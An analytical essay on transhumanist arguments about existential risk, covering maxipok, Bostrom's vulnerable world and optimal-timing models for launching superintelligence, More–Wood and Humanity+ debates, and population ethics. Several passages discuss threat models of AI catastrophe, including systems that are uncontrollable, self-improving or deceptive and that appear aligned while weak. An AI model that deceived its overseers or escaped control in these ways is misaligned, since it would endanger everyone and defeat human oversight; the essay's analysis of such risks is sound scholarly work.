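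Maxipok can also require haste. Suppose the technology would protect humanity from other existential dangers, such as engineered plagues, and that those dangers have a probability *r* of destroying humanity during the ten years of waiting. The chance of surviving is then 0.99 if the developers launch now and 0.995 × (1 − *r*) if they wait. Launching now is safer once *r* exceeds about 0.5 per cent. Bostrom put the total risk at 25 per cent or more, so he could hardly dismiss half a per cent in a decade as far-fetched. A participant in *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, a forum discussion of AI policy, sensibly adds that only the extra protection the new technology provides should count, because people could reduce most other existential risks by safer means, such as settling other worlds.

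More and Bostrom can therefore agree on every number and still disagree about the launch. Under expected value, a large enough benefit to people now alive can outweigh half a percentage point of extinction risk, whereas maxipok rules out that trade however large the benefit.

### Fuller's objection

Steve Fuller, a sociologist at the University of Warwick who co-wrote *The Proactionary Imperative*, thinks Bostrom has abandoned the spirit of the movement he helped to create. In a 2015 essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Fuller calls Bostrom's idea of existential risk "rather un-transhumanist in spirit". Fuller writes that Bostrom treats risk only as a threat and tries to prevent the worst consequences instead of considering what radical change might make possible.

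Fuller's model is Herman Kahn, a RAND Corporation strategist who in the 1950s and 1960s planned for the aftermath of nuclear war. Kahn suggested that a nuclear exchange would increase tolerance for human biological diversity, because radiation would produce so many mutations. According to Fuller, this kind of thinking gave people grounds in the 1960s to promote racially mixed marriages, surroundings suited to disabled people and a "do more with less" attitude that the ecology movement took up. He also credits preparations for nuclear war with producing the internet. He connects all this with "antifragility", the essayist Nassim Taleb's word for the ability to gain from shocks.

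Fuller's other example is the cyborg. Bostrom's scenario of a superintelligence that destroys humanity requires a sharp line between people and machines, but Fuller expects the two to merge. He accuses Bostrom of refusing to consider that being human might not depend on having the body of *Homo sapiens*.

Bostrom's definition refers to "Earth-originating intelligent life" rather than a species, and copied minds appear throughout his scenarios, so the accusation about bodies is wrong. The point about merging is stronger, since people who had become part machine might keep up with an artificial intelligence. But merging would help only if most people did it before a superintelligence arrived.

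In Kahn's case, the benefits Fuller lists came from preparing for a nuclear war that never happened. Bostrom also recommends preparation, and its benefits do not show that anyone gains from the disaster itself. The internet is also a doubtful example. Paul Baran, an engineer at RAND, designed a network that could survive an attack, but the builders of ARPANET, from which the internet grew, said they wanted to share scarce computers.

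A person, a firm or a nation can learn from a disaster and come out stronger only if it survives. Taleb himself accepted this limit in 2014, when he and four colleagues defended a precautionary principle for cases in which the harm could be total. Fuller writes that success depends on whether people, "perhaps of the following generation", come to see the changes as good. This partly concedes the point, because extinction would leave no following generation to judge them.

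Fuller addressed this the following year in a second essay for IEET. He argues that humans lack the power to make a weapon that would kill everybody and are strong enough to recover from their mistakes. He prefers Kahn's question of how to rebuild after losing 25 to 50 per cent of the world's population. Survivors might even rebuild faster than their ancestors built, just as late-industrialising countries learned from earlier ones. He therefore wants a society that is easy to repair rather than one designed to withstand only the stresses its planners foresaw.

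This is good advice for a partial catastrophe, and Bostrom's definition directs attention away from such cases. But Fuller's objection now depends on the prediction that nothing people build could kill everyone, and his only evidence is that the Cold War ended without a catastrophe. That war tested one technology, and if it had caused the extinction Bostrom fears, nobody would be left to cite it as evidence. In the case of the 1 per cent technology, Fuller in effect replaces the stated figure with zero.

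People can still learn about a large danger from near misses and small accidents that have the same causes. Whether they can use those lessons depends on how quickly the danger grows. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that if AI greatly speeds up technological change, institutions will not have time for "slow trial and error". If that forecast is right, even survivable mistakes might come too fast for anyone to learn from them.

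### Between a ban and a free hand

Bostrom's 2002 paper includes a policy that falls between stopping technology and leaving it alone. This policy, which he calls differential technological development, is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. Bostrom doubted that anyone could permanently prevent a technology with large commercial value, but thought that people could influence the order in which technologies arrive. For nanotechnology, the aim would be to have defences in place before many independent powers had the weapons.

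For the 1 per cent technology, this would mean paying for the safety research directly. If a large budget could fit ten years of safety work into three, patients would wait only three years for the same reduction in risk, and More and Bostrom would have much less to disagree about. But the policy depends on knowing in advance which technologies will protect people, and vaccine research, for instance, can also teach people how to make a virus more dangerous. More, who doubts that any group of experts can understand a whole society, has reason to doubt that experts can reliably separate protective inventions from dangerous ones.

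In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial technologies) or grey (mixed ones). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks readers to imagine that anyone could have made a nuclear explosion by passing an electric current through metal between two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have known beforehand that this was impossible, and if it had been possible, a few malicious people in each country could have ruined the world.

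The hypothesis is that continued technological development will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless humanity leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, the world cannot reliably solve problems that need all countries to cooperate, and people's motives vary widely, with some being destructive. Bostrom sets the threshold for devastation at the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of world output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis therefore covers disasters of the size Fuller discusses as well as extinction.

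Bostrom thinks extremely effective preventive policing would be the main protection against a weapon that anyone could make. He describes a "high-tech panopticon" in which everybody wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software screens the recordings, and officers respond to suspicious activity. Other black balls, such as a weapon that rewards whichever state strikes first, would call for stronger global governance. He thinks the hypothesis, if true, would give people a reason to want such a system, but he does not claim that it is true or that its truth would settle whether the system is desirable overall.

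### The danger from the remedy

For libertarian transhumanists, and for some people who fear AI, this protection could be worse than the danger. More (2006) objected that global regulation of nanotechnology would fail where people need it most, since no terrorist will submit a weapon to a government agency for approval, and that it might impose the most restrictive country's policies on everyone. To find the terrorist, an authority would have to watch everybody, not just inspect what people chose to show it. Bostrom's panopticon would do this, which answers More's objection about ineffectiveness but makes the oppression he objected to much worse.

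The investor Peter Thiel gave this fear a religious form in a series of private lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025. The Washington Post, which reviewed recordings, reported that he cast people who want to restrain science and technology as the Antichrist's supporters. He named Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of halting advanced AI, and the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg as examples. In Thiel's account, a future tyrant would win power by promising safety from catastrophe. The political part of this account is familiar, since governments have often used emergencies to acquire powers that they later kept.

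People who take AI risk seriously have made the same point without appealing to theology. In a comment on the forum post *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, one reader observes that people who put the chance of AI doom at 10 per cent used to be natural allies of those who put it above 80 per cent. The second group now favours regulation so sweeping that, in the commenter's view, it might cause an existential catastrophe through totalitarianism. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp note that the approach they criticise includes an overwhelming duty to avoid existential catastrophe, "including through exceptional actions".

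Bostrom's own definition of existential catastrophe includes permanent tyranny, so he has to count it in the same calculation as extinction. Delaying the 1 per cent technology by ten years gains half a percentage point. If enforcing the delay had more than about a half per cent chance of producing a permanent global tyranny, maxipok would favour launching now. More and Thiel are right that a remedy can be worse than the danger, but whether it is depends on the technology and on probabilities that neither they nor Bostrom supply. States can control a weapon that needs a large, visible factory by inspecting factories, as they do with uranium enrichment. They would need to monitor every home only if people could make the weapon at home.

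### More and Wood on artificial intelligence

More applied his principle to AI in a 2023 article, *Existential Risk vs. Existential Opportunity*. He argued that the case for caution leaves out how much people could gain, and that precautionary regulation forbids the trial and error they learn from. David Wood, a British futurist who shares More's hopes for the technology, replied within weeks in *The rise of AI* (Wood, 2023). He accused More of offering only two options: stopping out of fear or rushing ahead for the benefits. Wood compares humanity to travellers who see a fertile valley beyond a dangerous river and can look for a better crossing or build a bridge.

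More answered in the comments that he had never proposed rushing. His article recommended holding the makers and users of AI accountable through liability, product recalls, contract law and insurance, all of which would slow development somewhat. But he opposed a central department of AI. He cited the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as an agency whose incentives had led it to regulate harmfully, and he thought a new AI agency would do the same.

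More and Wood also disagreed about how to calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe. More had quoted a list by the essayist Rohit Krishnan of eight conditions for one, among them that the system is agentic, uncontrollable, self-improving and deceptive. If all eight must hold, the probability of catastrophe is the product of their probabilities, or about 0.4 per cent if each is 50 per cent. Wood objected that catastrophe could happen in many ways. Someone might misconfigure or hack an AI, or several AIs might interact in ways nobody foresaw. The probabilities of separate routes add up, so four independent routes at 1 per cent each give a total of nearly 4 per cent.

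More conceded that the multiplication had made him uneasy, and said that his list concerned one scenario, an AI that sets out to destroy humanity, whereas Wood was discussing all the risks of AI. To estimate the total risk, one multiplies the probabilities of the steps along each route and then adds the results for the different routes. But the steps are seldom independent. A system that can improve itself is probably also harder to control, so each probability has to assume that the earlier conditions already hold. A long list of conditions does not by itself show that an outcome is unlikely, since eight conditions at 90 per cent each still give about 43 per cent.

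Wood's most important distinction is between "harm" and "ruin". He agrees with More that people should make mistakes and learn from them where failures are local, but he thinks a risk of global ruin requires regulation in advance. More again responded by pointing to the incentives of agencies and the likelihood of regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator. This is a fair warning about agencies, but More's own remedy of liability and insurance does not directly address ruin. Liability deters a company because somebody may later sue it, and insurance works because the insurer can pay, but after extinction there would be no claimant and no court. Liability could still reduce the risk indirectly if it discouraged smaller accidents with the same causes. In *An audacious singularity analogy*, Wood (2025) has since restated his position that publicising the dangers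 of advanced AI is necessary but not sufficient for a good outcome.

In June 2025 More published *Putting Brakes on the Singularity*, the first essay in a series. He expects a surge of progress rather than a singularity, which here means a sudden and overwhelming change brought about by superintelligent machines. The brakes are obstacles that already exist, and he does not call for new ones. Firms took decades to reorganise around electricity and computers, and he thinks they will be slow to reorganise around AI. Laws differ between countries, and people distrust what is new to them. More also doubts that a machine as intelligent as a person would quickly design one far more intelligent, since that would take new insight into intelligence as well as faster processing.

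If he is right, society will get something like the ten-year delay without anyone imposing it, and trial and error will have time to work. In an August 2025 comment on the second essay in More's series, a reader pointed out that US productivity had grown by 110 per cent between 1950 and 1985 but by only 79 per cent in the following 35 years. In reply, someone agreed that AI had so far produced no sign of faster growth. These figures support More's claim about the economy, but they are much weaker evidence about safety, because slow adoption by businesses does not slow laboratory research, and a system could be dangerous before many firms had bought it.

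### The Humanity+ discussion of 2026

In January 2026, More debated these questions with Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More at an online event held by Humanity+, the former World Transhumanist Association. All four had been active on the Extropians' mailing list in the late 1990s. In *AI and Human Change*, her invitation to the event, Vita-More (2025) complained that the debate about AI had narrowed to "total prohibition or unquestioned acceleration".

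Yudkowsky came closest to prohibition. He had once promoted superintelligence, but in 2025 he published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to Stellar Moments' *Four Thinkers, One Question* (2026), a summary of the recording, he argued that catastrophe would follow from any "black box" method, one whose products their makers cannot inspect and understand. He said that teaching a weak system to say the right things does not show whether it will still be on people's side once it is much more intelligent than they are. This directly challenges trial and error, because the early trials would not reveal the error that matters. More found the argument compelling as a story but not as a proof, and asked why many AIs with different training would all turn against humans. Yudkowsky answered that an AI with a thousand goals, none friendly to people, would treat people much as an AI with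 one such goal would.

Sandberg, a neuroscientist who has worked at Oxford, took a position between them. He argued for several layers of imperfect safeguards, which engineers compare to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes rarely line up. He said that nuclear weapons need control from above, while antivirus firms and friendly hackers can contain computer viruses. AI, he said, may fall somewhere between. Vita-More wanted people to give some weight to machines' preferences instead of merely restraining the machines.

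More repeated that a ban would need a worldwide authoritarian regime. Yudkowsky described a treaty under which the United States and China would stop building AI and would bomb the data centres of any country that defied them. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), whose reviewer describes himself as firmly pro-AI, adds that Yudkowsky would count the treaty as a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. Sandberg thought that treaties have more force than people expect, but warned that AI will become harder to monitor than uranium enrichment as it grows more efficient. Yudkowsky has not given up on transhumanism. He told the others that he had some hope for making humans more intelligent, because many people are friendly to begin with and others could check whether they stayed that way.

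Stellar Moments reports Yudkowsky as saying that the four differed in their factual predictions, not their values. This is plausible for the main quarrel, since none of them wants AI to wipe out humanity, and Yudkowsky and More disagree enormously about how likely that is. Almost any set of values supports a halt if extinction is nearly certain, and almost none does if the risk is negligible, so people at the two extremes can attribute their whole disagreement to forecasts. But Mindplex also reports More's argument that everyone now alive is dying of ageing and that AI might prevent it. Forecasts cannot determine how many of those deaths AI would have to prevent to justify a given risk to everyone who might live later. That judgement could decide the matter for someone like Sandberg, who thinks the danger is real but perhaps manageable, as it did for the technology with a 1 per cent chance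 of causing extinction.

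## Whose lives count: the arguments for delay and for haste

Counting a trillion people who might never be born could change the right choice about the technology with a 1 per cent chance of ending humanity. Philosophers disagree about whether such people should count, and Bostrom has worked through both answers, hoping for advanced technology each time. In 2003 he argued that if possible people count, safety matters far more than speed. In 2026 he counted only people now alive and found that they might gain from the launch of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, even at a high risk of extinction.

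### Two ways of counting

Suppose a hundred people live on an island, and a drug would give each of them ten more healthy years but leave them all unable to have children. None of them minds. Without the drug, the island would have another hundred generations of a hundred people each. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effect on people who exist or will exist anyway. The drug adds 1,000 years of life and harms nobody, so by this standard the islanders should take it. An impersonal view also counts people whose existence depends on our choice. On that view, the drug prevents 10,000 lives, and if those lives would have been good, the loss is far greater than the gain.

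Future people still matter to some extent on the person-affecting view. If the islanders are going to have children whatever they do, burying poison under the beach would harm those children, and that harm counts. The view is appealing because nobody seems to be worse off for never having been born, and few people think a couple who decline to have a child have deprived anyone. Critics answer that, on this view, there would be nothing wrong with humanity dying out painlessly by having no more children, so long as nobody alive minded. It is also hard to explain on this view why creating a child who would only suffer is wrong, since the child would not otherwise exist.

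### Astronomical waste

Bostrom's *Astronomical waste* (2003) starts from the premise that stars are burning fuel that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. He takes the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived for roughly a century, every century of delay in settling the supercluster would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or about 10¹⁴ a second in Bostrom's rounding.

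A second estimate assumes that minds can run on computers. Bostrom supposes that one star could power 10⁴² operations per second and that a human brain needs about 10¹⁷, so each star could run 10²⁵ minds. Each century of delay would then mean 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for each second.

The moral premise is that these lives would be worth living and that, other things being equal, it is better for more such lives to exist. Standard utilitarians accept this, and Bostrom addresses the argument to them. Extinction would prevent all of these lives, while anything people do now could delay settlement by only years or decades, a tiny fraction of the billions of years that galaxies last. Avoiding extinction therefore matters more than haste, even though every second of delay would mean the loss of more lives than the Earth has ever held.

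Let *N* be the number of lives that settlement would add each year and *T* the number of years it could last. A delay of *d* years loses *N* × *d* lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a fraction *e* saves *e* × *N* × *T* lives in expectation. Safety is therefore worth the delay whenever

*d* < *e* × *T*.

If *T* is a billion years, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of ten million years. Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should maximise the probability that settlement eventually happens and care much less about when.

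The comparison does not depend on *N*, so a reader who finds 10³⁸ lives absurd can substitute ten billion and still prefer safety to speed. That preference depends on how long the future could last. The huge numbers matter when comparing future people with present ones. If 10²³ lives a century are at stake, even a tiny change in the risk of extinction outweighs anything that could happen to the eight billion people now alive.

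The figure of ten million years also depends on waiting being safe. As with maxipok, other dangers can reverse the advice. If those dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance of destroying humanity each year, ten years of delay would cancel the gain from the extra percentage point of safety.

Bostrom noted in the same paper that utilitarians who hold a person-affecting view should accept only a modified version of his conclusion. People alive today who might live long enough to enjoy the new technology have a reason to want it soon as well as safe. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* makes the similar point that present people may die in the next century and advanced technology may save them, according to a reading group's summary in *Superintelligence 27*. He first quantified this argument in 2026.

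### The 97 per cent threshold

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as some writers do. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine changes radically. He considers only people who already exist, a narrower group than some person-affecting views include, and asks when launching superintelligence would give them the longest and best lives on average.

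The simplest version offers two options, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, Bostrom gives people an average of 40 more years, roughly the difference between world life expectancy and the median age. With it, he assumes that rejuvenation would keep everyone's annual risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent. At that rate a person could expect to live another 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

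(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, that is, when *x* < 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 per cent.

The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent.

Bostrom's general formula also allows life to become better as well as longer. Let *m*₀ be the annual death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch, and let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. With a constant death rate *m*, a person can expect 1/*m* more years, so the future before launch is worth *q*₀/*m*₀ and the future after it *q*₁/*m*₁. Launching is better when

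*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If the 60 years were twice as good as the present 40, the threshold would rise from 33 to 67 per cent.

Bostrom later told a critic that it would be misleading to say the model shows a 97 per cent risk to be acceptable, since the model shows only what would raise life expectancy under the stated assumptions. That is the right way to read the model, but his own table of these thresholds is headed "Acceptable AI-risk".

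### How long to wait

Developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. In Bostrom's next model the risk of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls by a constant fraction each year, while people go on dying at the ordinary rate. If *r* is the continuous rate at which the risk falls, the expected remaining life from a launch at time *t* is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

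The first term is the life people can expect before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see the launch, multiplied by the chance that it succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. *E* is highest when the risk has fallen to

*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

In this model, 2.5 per cent of people die each year before the launch. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, *p*\* is about 19 per cent. At a risk of 50 per cent, a year's work removes five percentage points, which is enough to justify the deaths during that year. At 19 per cent, it removes about two points, which is too little to justify waiting. The table, from the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, gives the best delay for several starting risks.

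| Fall in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 6.8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8.2 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest delays come when the starting risk is high and safety work moves at an intermediate pace. Fast work shortens the wait because most of it is soon done, and very slow work often makes waiting pointless.

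These calculations value a year of life in the 31st century as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and Bostrom represents this with a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. Most of the 1,400 years then count for little, and the highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching drops from 97 to about 44 per cent. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 1 per cent a year, the best choice changes from launching at once to waiting 29 years. But if life after the launch would be much better than life now, discounting favours an earlier launch, because waiting also postpones the better life. If it is twice as good, the best choice in the same case is again to launch at once.

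People may also value their first extra decades more than their last. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them. Bostrom uses estimates from health economics in which the value of a life is proportional to its length, adjusted for quality and discounting, raised to the power 0.74. Doubling a life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable, so a person should accept the gamble only if the chance of winning is above 60 per cent.

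Adding this caution lengthens the delays but still permits large risks. If safety work removes a tenth of the risk each year, anyone who starts with a risk of 50 per cent or more should launch when the chance of killing everybody has fallen to about 21 per cent. This is one of Bostrom's more careful settings. If safety work halves the risk every year, the threshold is about 4 per cent.

### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

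Nobody can yet launch a superintelligence, so Bostrom separates the time until developers have artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he does not define precisely, from any pause before they deploy it widely. He expects safety work to speed up once researchers can study the system itself and use it in their work. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and risk falls by 10 per cent a year until then. Once the system exists, risk falls at an annual rate of 70 per cent for the first 3.6 months, 25 per cent for the next year, 10 per cent for the following five years and 2 per cent thereafter.

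In this scenario, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk today is 20 per cent and 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent. Bostrom then considers the case where people can also choose the speed of development. With a 20 per cent risk, they should reach AGI as fast as they can and then pause for 1.3 years, which brings the launch forward by 3.7 years. His slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing AGI quickly and being ready to slow down before deploying it.

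Testing can work better than setting a launch date in advance. Bostrom adds tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, and lets developers launch earlier if it passes and later if it fails. In the same scenario, where developers start out not knowing how dangerous the system is, testing raises the average pause from 1.5 to 3 years and reduces the average risk at launch from 15.1 to 11.5 per cent. Testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

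The advice to hurry towards AGI depends on a guess that its arrival will bring a burst of safety work. It also assumes that the system will do little harm while researchers study it. Bostrom acknowledges that there may be no single moment of launch, and he runs one version of his model in which the ordinary death rate doubles once AGI exists. The best pauses are then shorter, because more people die during the wait. But if studying the finished system could cause the catastrophe, the extra danger would begin when people built it, and reaching that point early would be much less attractive.

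Bostrom grants that a badly run pause is open to the same familiar objections as a ban, since work might move to secret or military projects and the controls might become permanent. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, because the pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. He adds that leads were only a few months long when he wrote, so such a pause would be short.

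Bostrom claims less in the paper than its slogan suggests. He leaves the impersonal view for future work, along with the moral status of digital minds and other subjects he calls "arcane". He writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In a note to the forum version, he says that other important factors would affect the best timing overall, and that the impersonal analysis "might never get done".

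### What the calculation leaves out

In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, calls this a way for Bostrom to promote haste while disclaiming it. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this half of the analysis first, when a misaligned superintelligence might arrive before the other half does. Commenters on LessWrong, the forum where Bostrom posted the paper, also predicted that people would quote the surgery comparison and forget the qualifications. Bostrom granted that this was plausible and said it had happened to much of his other work.

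Some commenters rejected the person-affecting view outright. One compared it to the outlook of someone who would kill others to avoid dying, and argued that it would have led earlier generations to risk human extinction for any slim chance of immortality. "Any" is too strong, because an elixir with a one-in-a-million chance of working fails Bostrom's test. But a 5 per cent chance of 1,400 years is worth 70 years in expectation, which is more than 40, so by the same test a generation with that chance should accept a 95 per cent risk of being the last. Bostrom replied that he does not claim the person-affecting view is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a sounder view, and that it is worth finding out what each part implies. His earlier papers did the same for the impersonal view, which he considers even further from how governments behave.

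A person-affecting view can also count people's own wishes, which raises a different problem. Parents want their children to have good lives, and many people want the world not to end. On children, Bostrom replies that adults also have parents who are close to death, so the two concerns roughly cancel out. This is reasonable for children already alive, but it does not cover a wish for grandchildren or for humanity to go on. He concedes that these wishes would need the analysis he has set aside.

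The strength of such wishes is uncertain. Häggström expects that an average person, if asked, would accept less than a 1 per cent risk of an AI apocalypse in exchange for a thousand-year life, but he cites no survey. A commenter on the other side cited research by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which participants did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked about it without further explanation. Neither Häggström's estimate nor this research shows how much risk people would accept for themselves.

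Even a modest concern for later generations makes the best launch date much later. One commenter reran Bostrom's first timing model, assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for everyone who comes after them. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent a year, the selfish optimum is to launch after about nine years, at a risk of 32 per cent. With the sacrifice, the optimum is to launch after almost 22 years, at a risk of about 16 per cent.

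The averages also don't show who gains and who loses. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so their own interests favour an earlier launch. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off should therefore favour less delay. He rejects the opposing view that a person who has lived about seventy years has had a full life, which would favour the young and a longer wait. His reason is that much of what makes extra years in old age unattractive is illness and loneliness, which he supposes superintelligence would cure.

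A commenter found a harder case in a footnote, where Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of people who die. On that reading, two launches are equally acceptable at the 97 per cent threshold, one with a 97 per cent chance of killing everybody and one certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would find the second monstrous, yet the first is arguably worse, since it would probably leave nobody to have descendants. Bostrom replied that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from allowing technology to advance, and that the second launch leaves a terrible inequality between survivors and victims. Both replies explain why a person might reject the second launch, but because they rely on something other than life expectancy, they also confirm that raising its average is not enough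 to justify the first.

The model also leaves out consent. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but that developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. He calls Bostrom's silence on the matter elitist. Bostrom answered a similar complaint on LessWrong by saying that a patient makes the final decision about surgery, but others can still analyse the risks to inform it, and that an analysis of AI is likewise useful whoever makes the decision. This defends the calculation but not the comparison with surgery, because a patient who chooses an operation risks only their own life, while a company that launches a superintelligence would risk the lives of everyone, including people who had refused.

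### Treating ageing first

The case for haste would weaken if people had another way to avoid dying of old age. David Wood proposes one in *Removing the pressure to rush* (2026), which appeared at about the same time as Bostrom's paper but does not mention it. Wood thinks despair about ageing makes people more willing to gamble on AI. He wants to use existing biotechnology and AI to treat ageing by repairing damage in the body, without first working out how the damage arises.

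Wood's evidence would come from mice. The Longevity Escape Velocity Foundation, where he is part-time executive director, wants to take ordinary mice aged 18 months, which would usually live to about 30 months, and at least double the time they have left. Its first project, which ran from 2023 to 2025, combined four treatments. Wood reports that their effects added up but fell short of this goal. A second project, for which he is raising money, is meant to combine eight. Even if it succeeds in mice, the treatments might not work in people.

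Bostrom's formulas support the logic of Wood's proposal. If medicine alone could raise remaining life expectancy from 40 to 700 years, the threshold for launching now rather than never would fall from 97 to 50 per cent. Bostrom writes that if people became confident that age-related decline would soon slow by 90 per cent, it might make sense to wait 50 years for a much safer AI. He told commenters that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the delay that is best for existing people, but that it had been slow. Some commenters objected that he models such a breakthrough without estimating how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the comparison with surgery assumes that no other treatment is coming, and he and Wood disagree on that forecast.

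### How much population ethics decides

The two views can lead to very different launch dates for the same AI system. Suppose the system has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone if launched now, and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. For people now alive, Bostrom's first timing model puts the best launch about eight months away. If all that matters is whether humanity has its long future, and other dangers have a 0.1 per cent chance of ending it each year, waiting is worthwhile until the yearly fall in AI risk drops to 0.1 percentage points. The best launch is then about 29 years away, when the risk from AI is just under 1 per cent.

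Forecasts still matter within each view. If the other dangers were ten times as great, the delay favoured by the impersonal view would shrink from 29 years to about eight. Both views would favour an immediate launch if the AI's risk were only half a per cent, and a wait of more than a decade if it were 80 per cent. Population ethics makes the most difference between these extremes, where the danger is serious but an individual facing death from old age might still accept it.

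Attitudes to technology have a smaller and less obvious role. The 97 per cent threshold assumes that 1,400 years of life are worth 35 times as much as 40. A bioconservative who saw no value in living beyond another 60 years would put the threshold at 33 per cent, even on a person-affecting view. Wanting the 1,400 years does not by itself settle the timing. A follower of More's proactionary principle would still have to decide whether to count people who would never be born among the losses.

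## How values for a posthuman future are chosen

Anyone deciding how much risk to take for a 1,400-year life needs some idea of what that life would be worth, but nobody has lived one. Its worth is even harder to judge if the people living it would think and feel in new ways. In *Transhumanist Values*, Bostrom compares present humans to chimpanzees, who lack the mental capacity to understand human ambitions, philosophies or relationships. Humans may be just as unable to understand the concerns of posthumans. He still thinks humans have a reason to explore posthuman life, and that this reason can come from values they already hold.

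### Values people do not know they have

Bostrom bases his answer on a theory that the American philosopher David Lewis published in 1989. Under this dispositional theory of value, something is a value for you exactly when you would want to want it if you were perfectly acquainted with it and thinking as clearly as possible. "Want to want" excludes cravings that a person would rather not have. If a smoker craves cigarettes but wishes he didn't, smoking need not be one of his values. Acquaintance means knowing what a thing is like, which takes more than a description. Nicholas Agar, a New Zealand philosopher who rejects Bostrom's conclusion, gives the example of a music lover who does not yet appreciate Bach's Mass in B Minor. The Mass may already be among the music lover's musical values if he would enjoy it once he knew it well.

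Bostrom applies the theory to posthuman life in four steps:

1. What is valuable for a person depends on what they would want to want under ideal conditions, which may differ from anything they want now.
2. Nobody today meets those conditions for posthuman life, because people lack the senses to experience it and the intelligence to think it through.
3. Some posthuman goods may therefore be things that people do not want, and do not even want to want, but would want to want under ideal conditions.
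4. Any such goods are values for people now, because of dispositions they already have.

If this is right, exploring posthuman life does not require anyone to give up their present values or to prefer posthumans to humans. Bostrom says that the right way to favour human beings is to help them realise their ideals, some of which may be unattainable with human biology. But the third step claims only that such goods may exist. A person who came to know posthuman life fully might equally reject it. To show that people would probably want it, Bostrom needs evidence about what they would choose if they were better informed.

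### The argument from gradual improvement

Bostrom (2008), in *Why I Want to be a Posthuman When I Grow Up*, tries to supply that evidence. He argues that some possible posthuman lives would be very good, and that becoming posthuman could be very good for most people now alive. He sets aside whether the change is feasible, safe or good for society, and he grants that some posthuman lives would be wretched. The essay concerns three capacities: healthspan (the ability to stay healthy and active), cognition (including memory, reasoning and the appreciation of music or humour) and emotion (the ability to enjoy life and respond appropriately to it).

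Nick Bostrom asks the reader to imagine improving a little at a time. Your bad knee heals, you remember names when you need them, and difficult books begin to make sense. You give up four hours of television a day to play the saxophone and write a novel. Much later you celebrate your 170th birthday, stronger than ever, and listen to music that is to Mozart "what Mozart is to bad Muzak". Each change looks like an improvement on the last, and no step seems to be the point where a sensible person should stop.

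Bostrom backs the story with evidence that people already want more of these capacities. In one survey, only 27 per cent of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond, but 64 per cent said reaching 100 would be worth a lifetime of careful diet, exercise and no smoking. He suspects that people see the first question as a chance to show that they have come to terms with death, and the second as more of a real choice.

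He gives most weight to people who have experienced the condition in question. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than be paraplegic, but most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. Similarly, a 90-year-old can judge the value of another year at that age better than a 20-year-old can. In one study, 414 hospital patients aged 80 to 98 were asked how much of their remaining time they would trade for excellent health. About 41 per cent would give up none, and another 28 per cent would give up at most one month in twelve.

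For cognition, Bostrom observes that gifted people seem at least as eager as others to improve their gifts. He argues that if gains are worth having throughout the human range, it would be odd if they became worthless just above it. He acknowledges that his evidence is anecdotal and that the talented may have wanted to excel from the start, in which case their enthusiasm is no evidence of the value of talent. For emotion, he compares people today to children, who cannot see why adults make so much fuss about romantic love.

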